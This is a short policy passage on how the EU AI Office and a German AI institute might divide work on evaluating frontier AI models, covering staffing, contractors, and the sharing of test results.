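The EU has legal power over access to frontier models, so its priority should be a permanent team at the AI Office, with contractors for work that doesn't require secret information. Germany has no such power, but it can offer cybersecurity experts and classified knowledge. Its institute would probably contribute most by building tests that the AI Office cannot build and agreeing with the Office in advance on how to send it the results.
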